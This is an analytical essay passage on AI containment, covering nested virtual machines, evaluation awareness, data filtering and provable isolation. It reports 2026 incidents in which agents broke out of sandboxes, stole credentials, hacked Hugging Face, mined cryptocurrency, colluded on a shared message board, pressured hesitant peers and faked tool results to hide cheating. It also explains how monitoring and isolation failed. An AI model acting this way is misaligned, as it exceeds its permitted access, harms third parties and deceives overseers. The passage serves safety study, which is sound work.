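Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests an easier deception, running virtual machines inside other virtual machines. An AI that broke out of the innermost one would find itself in what looked like an ordinary computer. If it mistook this "fake level of reality" for the real host and began to act freely, operators watching from further out could stop it.

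Armstrong thought false levels would be useful for a highly technical oracle that people ask highly technical questions. He doesn't explain why, but such an oracle would presumably see little of ordinary human life, so it would have less to compare a false level with. An AI that knows how people use computers is harder to deceive, because a machine with no old files, users or network traffic would look suspicious to it. An AI that has heard of nested virtual machines also can't be sure that any level is the last. It may therefore keep behaving well after its first escape, and the operators would learn less from watching it.

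### When a bug is part of the physics

*The AGI Containment Problem* includes a thought experiment about an AI that is as capable as one of the smartest humans and whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. It starts by running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows. It finds some programming mistakes, which it has no reason to treat differently from the rest of the game, because they are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours.

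Human players have used such mistakes to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. A player who can do that can set the score to the largest number the game can store, which is

2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

The AI might stop there. But testing software often copies the score into a format that can hold larger numbers, which makes an even higher score possible outside the game. If the AI finds another flaw and gets its code running on the host computer, it will have broken out of two restricted environments and received an enormous reward each time. On the host, it might discover the internet, humanity and other copies of the game with low scores, and then try to raise those scores.

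The AI in this story starts with no wish to escape and no knowledge that there is an outside, so keeping it ignorant of people would not have prevented the escape. The designers wrongly assumed that it would keep to the rules they had in mind, when it could learn only the rules they had programmed.

The first step of the story, finding a bug, has already happened. In 2018, Chrabąszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported in *Back to Basics* that a program trained on the Atari game Q*bert had found an apparently unknown bug through trial and error and used it to earn close to a million points. The program did nothing outside the game. The later steps need an AI that can reason about the machinery that produces its world, which is why Babcock and colleagues imagined one with human-level intelligence.

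### How much can a system infer from very little?

How well a simulated world or restricted input works depends partly on how much an AI can infer from a few clues. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that it could infer a great deal. In the story, humanity is much more intelligent than today, and the stars begin to flicker, about one a second. After a month and a half, people have received about half a megabyte of data. They notice that the bits form a grid, and after years of work they decide that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and supports this theory.

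The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they are running our universe as a simulation. Humans work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid and persuade them to provide internet access. This takes half a billion years for humanity but three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a system can learn from a given amount of data. One bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. So n bits can single out one of at most

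2^n

equally likely possibilities. His point is that this limit is very generous. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a detailed reply in 2023. It grants that the first few images would teach the AI a lot. Two pictures of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might suggest acceleration. But later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed, and a picture taken with the lens cap on contains almost nothing useful however many pixels it has.

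Gravity is a good example, because the evidence for it is not in the video. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

(6.67 × 10^−11) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple by about 1.3 billionths of a metre. (titotal gives a distance less than a tenth as long, but the argument holds with either figure.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The video shows both apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which seems to be evidence against the idea that masses attract. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10^25 times heavier than an apple lies out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that things just fall. Physicists measured the attraction between small objects with equipment built for the purpose, and no amount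 of thinking could replace that measurement.

At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the two pictures, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory. An AI that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed, even though the theory describes ours.

This supports Chalmers's proposal in one respect, since an AI in a world with invented physics can't learn our physics from experiments there. But a contained AI may not need our physics. It would be more interested in whether anyone designed its world, and in what the designers want and overlook. An artificial world contains plenty of evidence about its designers, including the rules, language and rewarded tasks they chose and the bugs they left in.

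Armstrong is more concerned with the operators' own questions. They might ask an AI raised in an artificial world how thick a steel cable should be for a lift that carries eight people with a total weight of 600 kilograms. The question reveals that people outside make steel, live or work in tall buildings and weigh about 75 kilograms each. It also suggests that they need help with engineering.

Nobody can list everything a question reveals. Armstrong explains this with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Finding a short program for data means finding patterns in it. No general procedure can compute this length, and a superintelligence would estimate it better than its operators could. Except in certain closed situations, the operators would therefore give away information without knowing it. Armstrong therefore expects less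 from restricting input than from false levels of reality. He sees it as useful only for keeping the oracles whose answers he wanted to compare ignorant of each other's motives.

The AI researcher Dileep George was less worried. In *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (2016), written for the World Economic Forum, he argued that human-level AI would arrive slowly, through many steps that people would notice and celebrate. If so, operators could measure how much each generation infers from limited evidence before they build the next. But he was arguing about how quickly people could build such a system, not how much it could infer once built. He was also writing before large language models, which in a few months of training take in much of what people have written.

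### Language models have already read about us

Developers train language models on books, websites and computer code, so before anyone puts a model in a sandbox, it has already learned a great deal about human psychology, operating systems and AI safety research, including proposals for containing AI. Yudkowsky and titotal both imagine an AI that starts with almost no knowledge instead. Restricting a language model's input during a run can hide the operators' names or the details of their monitoring, but to withhold general knowledge, developers have to filter the training data.

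Most experiments on filtering training data have targeted knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing and had little effect on its other abilities.

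O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got stronger results on biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, far more than earlier safeguards could, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use the information if it appeared in their context, for example through a search tool, so filtering alone does not keep it from a model with open internet access.

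Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They estimated that their largest filtered models did only as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less computing power.

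Containment would require filtering much broader subjects. Weapons biology is a small part of what people write, but human motives appear in almost all of it. The Ranke-4B models, announced in late 2025, show how much would remain even after a drastic cut. Their developers trained them only on texts from before fixed dates, the earliest of which is 1913. The texts used for the 1913 model should contain nothing about electronic computers, but they contain plenty about flattery, fraud and persuasion. Removing those subjects as well would leave a model that could hardly hold a conversation, and a model trained on nothing about computers can't write software.

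A model can also piece together facts that the filter removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave a model extra training on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code. No training document said which city it was, and each distance looked harmless by itself, but the model could combine them and say that the city was Paris. This is a modest version of what Armstrong feared.

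A more practical aim is to remove what models don't need for their work, such as descriptions of particular safety tests and monitoring systems. Developers can also change what a model reads about AI in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made a model behave worse, while extra documents about AI systems behaving well reduced its rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Adding text may therefore be more useful than withholding it, although this changes the model's inclinations and doesn't reduce what it knows about the outside world.

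### Recognising a test

Most safety tests of language models take place in small simulated worlds. For example, researchers invent a company, fill its inbox with fictional emails and give an agent the chance to do something wrong. The results are a good guide to the agent's real behaviour only if it would act the same way in a real company. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this less certain.

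Armstrong anticipated the problem in discussing whether to leave a tempting prize where an oracle was forbidden to go. He considered this important for testing early systems but nearly useless for a superintelligent one, which would recognise the trap. Current models fall somewhere between the two. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate an example from a test as more likely to be a test than an example from real use about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

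Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

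Awareness of being tested has since become very common in some tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The two figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they can't show how fast awareness has grown. Anthropic says the newer model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

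The 96 per cent figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work, because that also depends on how often it suspects a test during real work. If it suspected one in 90 per cent of real jobs, its suspicion would hardly distinguish the two. If it suspected one in only 5 per cent, suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests, and the model could behave well in most tests and differently in real work.

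Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of actual use. Chalmers's advice to remove signs of design from a simulated universe also applies to a simulated office. Removing these signs gets harder as models improve, because they can notice smaller flaws.

Another response is to change the model's internal state during the test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a particular style when it thought it was in a test. They then adjusted its internal activity to suppress that belief, and it wrote as it did in ordinary use even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew what difference in behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it. It would be harder to tell whether the suppression had worked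 on a model that hides something unknown.

### Would doubt make an AI cautious?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that operators who can't convince an AI that its simulated world is real might still benefit if the AI is unsure whether the real world is a simulation. An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation, where someone is watching and will reward good behaviour or punish bad, might behave cautiously even if nobody is watching. The operators would not have to build the simulation, as long as the AI took the possibility seriously.

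Whether this would deter an AI depends on what it wants. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation where any attempt to seize power fails and earns nothing. Let G be the value it places on a successful attempt in the real world, which we assume would always succeed, and C the value it places on cooperating in either case. Cooperation is the better choice if

(1 − p) × G < C.

If C is 10 and G is 12, a 17 per cent probability of being in a simulation is enough to deter the AI. If G is 100, the probability must be above 90 per cent. If G is a million times C, the AI has to be almost certain that it is in a simulation. The deterrent is therefore weakest for AIs that would gain a lot from power, which are the kind that worry people most.

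On a hopeful reading of Bostrom's suggestion, an AI's doubt about whether its surroundings are real is an extra barrier that doesn't depend on flawless software. A model that suspected a test in almost every situation, including real ones, might behave well everywhere. The less hopeful reading is that the AI is only waiting until it is convinced that its surroundings are real, and the operators can't infer from its good behaviour what it would do then. The humans in Yudkowsky's story behave this way. They decide not to look for bugs in their simulation in case they shut themselves down, but they still plan their escape. An AI in doubt would also act on its best guess about what the simulators want, and it might not guess that they want it to obey its operators.

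*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the AI would not doubt for long that its world was real. The real world is vast and detailed, and it contains a plausible account of how the AI came to exist. It also contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI, whereas most simulated environments are much smaller than the AI inside them. A superintelligent AI could also act on something complicated, such as the stock market, and check whether the consequences looked right. To fake them, the simulation's builders would have to work out how a whole economy would respond to moves that no human could have planned.

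This argument is persuasive for an AI that can observe the world freely, but one confined to a text terminal sees hardly any of that detail and can't trade on the stock market. Its doubts could last as long as its input stayed restricted. If it escaped, it would have a good opportunity to resolve them, and the deterrent would weaken just when the other barriers had failed.

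## What resources can a contained system acquire, and what happened in 2026?

An AI can weaken its containment without escaping. It may be able to gain access, computing power and help, each of which can make the next barrier easier to pass. In 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that agents had exceeded their intended limits, mostly in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's case is the largest, and the company and outside reviewers have described it in unusual detail.

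### Resources that weaken a box

Most sandboxes depend on shared services, such as one that supplies software packages. If agents in different sandboxes can both read from and write to such a service, they can exchange information that the operators meant to keep apart. If the service has its own internet connection, an agent that takes control of the service can use that connection.

Credentials are passwords, keys and other codes that prove a user's right to enter a system. An agent with a valid credential doesn't have to find a flaw in the system, and its visits may look like ordinary use in the logs. One credential often leads to others, because people store credentials in files that the first one can unlock. People also publish credentials by accident, so an agent that reaches the internet can collect some without breaking into anything.

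Computing power outside the sandbox is useful to a contained model because the operators' rules don't apply there. A hijacked server can make connections that the sandbox would refuse, and its programs keep running after the operators have wiped the sandbox. Stopping the model doesn't remove those programs, and the developer may not know which machines need cleaning up.

Other agents can help by sharing what they find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

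1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70 per cent,

whether or not they can communicate. But if they can't, only one or two agents are likely to be able to use the flaw, and if they can, all 1,200 may.

The difference is much greater when a breach takes several steps. If it needs three such flaws, an isolated agent has to find all three, and the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is about one in a million. If the agents share everything, only one of them has to find each flaw, and the group's chance is 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent. Real agents would probably do worse than this, since copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Even so, operators who test one agent alone could badly underestimate what a group can do.

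### May and June: notes in a shared service

OpenAI's incident began during training, before any hacking test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that required files from the internet, which it had no permission to access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent attacked the internal service that supplied software packages to try to get online through it. The attack failed but left a file in the service.

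On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing database file and left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credential, which let them write to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service while taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model is given a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag.

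On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the evaluation could continue. The activity went on for another week, until it crashed the service on 4 July.

Investigators found an unauthorised administrator account the next day and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and they withdrew the shared credential and blocked the flaw they had discovered. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

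### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service within minutes of midnight on 8 July. Later that day they set up a new message board. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Others took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, giving the agents a base outside OpenAI.

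Some agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data, first to read more credentials and then to run their own commands on its servers. They went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

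By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out that day and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, agents using a different model found key material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service.

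An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face and told the public the next day.

### Which assumptions failed

On 9 July, the virtual machine failed to keep an agent from controlling the layer around its sandbox. But agents had reached the internet more than a day earlier through the package service, which they could use from an intact sandbox. When one of the agents that controlled its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it also used the package service. A flawless virtual machine with the same connection to that service would therefore have left the main route to the internet open.

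OpenAI also assumed that runs in separate software containers could not communicate, but the package service remained after each run ended, and any agent could leave notes there for others. Rebuilding the service removed the old notes but did not change the weights of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents were using the first message board. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs. The new board appeared a day after testing resumed.

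The restriction on network access covered the agents' direct connections, but not what they could make another machine do for them. The package service had internet access to download packages. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to be able to trust the service or confine it as strictly as the agents. OpenAI had done neither well enough, so the service undermined both the separation between runs and the restriction on network access.

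Monitoring failed largely because of how people handled the information. The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff roughly understood what the agents were doing, but they let the test continue. The people leading the July response did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

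### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw, which is more than the share that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, and a model may have obtained some flags without using the intended flaw.

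The agents did not know how lenient the scoring was. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking the programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about this scorer, when they could have had full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

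Agents that could spend more effort on reasoning were also more likely to use the message board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning effort than its public products do, to measure the most its models could achieve. This may be partly because a longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board. But OpenAI also saw some agents turn to riskier methods as they used more effort, and they rarely gave up.

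In a later experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and supporting software from its public products, and measured how often they tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler instructions used for research models. This result is preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

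A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when there are many agents. If one agent in 20 would otherwise attack, the reduction lowers this to one in 2,000. A test with 20,000 agents would still produce about ten attackers, and any of them could post what it found for the other agents.

Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the internal model's training runs.

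Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on 80 exercises in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model without that training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests are better evidence of what the model would try than of whether it would succeed.

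### What the outside reviewers found

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the transcripts of about 1,300 agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July. These agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

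The agents divided up the work. One with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Others near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The reviewers doubt that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, could have achieved some of these results.

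OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is better evidence for the "basic AI drives" thesis than a single agent looking for answers would be. But the group was still aiming for good scores, and nothing suggests that the agents wanted the resources for their own sake.

Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents also pressured each other in this case, whereas safety tests usually examine whether an AI can persuade a person.

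The reviewers also found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the false results were small trials of a method for hiding cheating from the scorer, and the agents' written reasoning showed no intention of deceiving human readers. But investigators have to rely on the same transcripts. Babcock and colleagues had called for a container in which the AI has no control over its logs, and this container did not meet that requirement.

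The attack slowed down before OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The reviewers think an external process shut them down, so luck may be part of the reason the breach wasn't larger.

OpenAI chose the period and questions the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Because of these limits, the review did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's safeguards.

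The reviewers accepted no payment. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking.

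### Misconfiguration, breached isolation and instructed tests

Other disclosures in 2026 sounded similar, and headline writers often called them escapes, but they are evidence of different things. If a model breaks through working isolation, that shows it is able to. If someone left the network open by mistake, the case mainly shows how the model behaves with access it wasn't supposed to have. If someone told the model to escape, its success is little evidence of whether it would have tried without being told.

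| Case | What the agent was doing | How it got access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two models, July | Hacking test | Breached isolation |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | Trying to escape, as instructed | Breached isolation |
| Alibaba, coding agent | Training exercises | Unauthorised outgoing connections |
| Anthropic, three models, disclosed in July | Hacking exercises | Misconfiguration |
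| UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5, disclosed in August | Security test | Deliberate internet access |
| Meta, Muse Spark, disclosed in August | Security test | Misconfiguration |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3, disclosed in August | Test of defensive security skills | Misconfiguration |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and sent the message. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos Preview Reportedly Posted Sandbox Exploit Details to Public Websites* (2026) records that the model also went beyond its instructions by publishing details of its method.

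In an earlier case, Alibaba researchers were training an agent to write software when the company's firewall reported attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the times of the alerts matched training runs in which the agent was using its tools. Without being told to, the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining, neither of which its tasks required.

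Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal, so this case looks more like general resource acquisition than a search for test answers does. The behaviour alone can't show whether the agent had any plan for the money. A firewall detected the problem, which did not show up in the measurements that researchers normally use to follow training.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. All involved exercises from Irregular, an outside testing company. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

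The models reacted differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
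- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

These models treated the belief that nothing was real as a reason to be less careful, whereas Bostrom had suggested that an AI might behave more cautiously if it suspected its world was a simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, not that it has no internet access. A model can still follow that instruction if the network settings are wrong and give it access.

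In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

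The same statement describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Even a sandbox that works perfectly can't prevent this kind of harm, because the operators have chosen to allow the access.

Meta's incident came from another error at Irregular. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who said that a misconfiguration "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular said that the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated action. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and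 Anthropic from the flaw that OpenAI's agent exploited.

The American research firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and announced that the model had escaped from a sandbox developed by the UK institute. RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration in the sandbox software. This case is harder to classify because the model used a gap that should have been closed, but did not have to defeat a working barrier. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that the model did not go on to hack anyone else.

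### How often do models cross a boundary?

Incident reports rarely give a rate, because they describe only the runs that went wrong. Anthropic's July review, an exception, found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the network may have been properly closed in many of them. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be about one in 167.

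OpenAI's figures depend just as much on which agents one counts. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack, but they had already broken the rules by using the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of it.

In August, Anthropic reported on a second search, of transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had used various configuration errors but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox. The search relied on automated monitors, which could have missed some cases.

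The rate is probably lower in everyday use than in hacking tests, because ordinary work should give an agent less reason to use an opening in its sandbox. Nobody can calculate the everyday rate from the tests without knowing how often real sandboxes have such openings.

A search of past transcripts also reveals little about whether a sandbox would hold against a model determined to escape, because many of the models may have had no reason to try. Anthropic is examining that question separately by telling unreleased models to attempt an escape. A rate calculated from separate runs can't be applied to a group of agents like OpenAI's, in which one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, and agents with impossible tasks had days to look for a way around them.

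## Can containment be proved secure?

A proof covers every possible run, so it could show how a container would hold up against an attack that nobody has tried, which old transcripts can't do. This is why the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* reserve heavy containment for cases when "nothing but a provable guarantee of security will do". Computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to conflict. One rules out a perfect test for harmful programs, while others show that particular operating systems keep programs apart.

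### The impossibility result

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues treat an AI as a program R that receives an input D describing the state of the world. They divide containment into two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" if it would not.
- Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

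The harming problem is to write a program that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that this is impossible, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program T, started on input I, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every T and I.

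The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any T and I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone.
2. If T stops, it carries out a routine that harms people.

HaltHarm never reaches the second step if T runs forever. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I.

A perfect harm checker could determine whether T stops by analyzing HaltHarm, without running either program. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

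Therefore, no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program causes harm. People can still answer the question for many particular programs. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are small abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all, and when they wrote, nobody had settled the case of machines with five states. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

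### What a container does not have to decide

The impossibility result depends on defining control as blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A container that blocks everything never lets a harmful program run. A more useful container could allow only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would block some harmless programs, which makes it less useful but no less safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must accept at least a small error rate when they decide whether a machine is harmful, but their theorem doesn't rule out a container whose only errors are blocking harmless programs.

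Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, stress that the result concerns arbitrary AIs. Engineers could instead start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could also make sure that every run stops. A typical neural network already does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so if its input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all

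2^L

possible inputs. That makes the question decidable but hardly practical. An input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has some 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent that keeps calling a model may also never stop, unless its operators limit the number of steps.

An easier method is to filter the output. A second program checks each answer and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless standard reply. This works for any model that is certain to stop, even if nobody understands how the model works. But the checking program is easy to write only for simple rules, such as "a number between 0 and 1", and very hard to write for a rule like "a plan that will not hurt anyone".

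Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions like these can help with a superintelligence, because it would need a fully general programming language and would take the state of the world as input. This objection is strong against proofs about the AI but much weaker against proofs about the container, which is a separate and far simpler program. A hypervisor can keep its guest out of the host's memory without predicting what the guest will do, and a theorem about the hypervisor can hold for every possible guest.

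*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any sufficiently expressive system of logic will fail to prove some true statements, so some safe AIs may have no proof of safety in that system. Designers of a container can choose a simpler design when a proof fails, so this limit matters to them only if no workable design can be proved secure.

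### Non-interference

The property that designers of a container usually want to prove is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It means that nothing the AI does inside the container changes what an observer outside can see. Let a and a′ be any two courses of action inside, and let x be everything that happens outside. Non-interference requires

view(a, x) = view(a′, x)

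for every a, a′ and x, where "view" is everything the observer sees.

For example, suppose an AI and an outside program share a disk with 100 places for files. Neither can open the other's files, but both can check how many places are free. If the AI creates a file, the outside program finds 99 free places instead of 100. By creating a file or not, the AI can send one bit without breaking any rule about access. The operating system can close this channel by giving each program 50 places of its own, so that the outside program finds 50 free places whatever the AI does.

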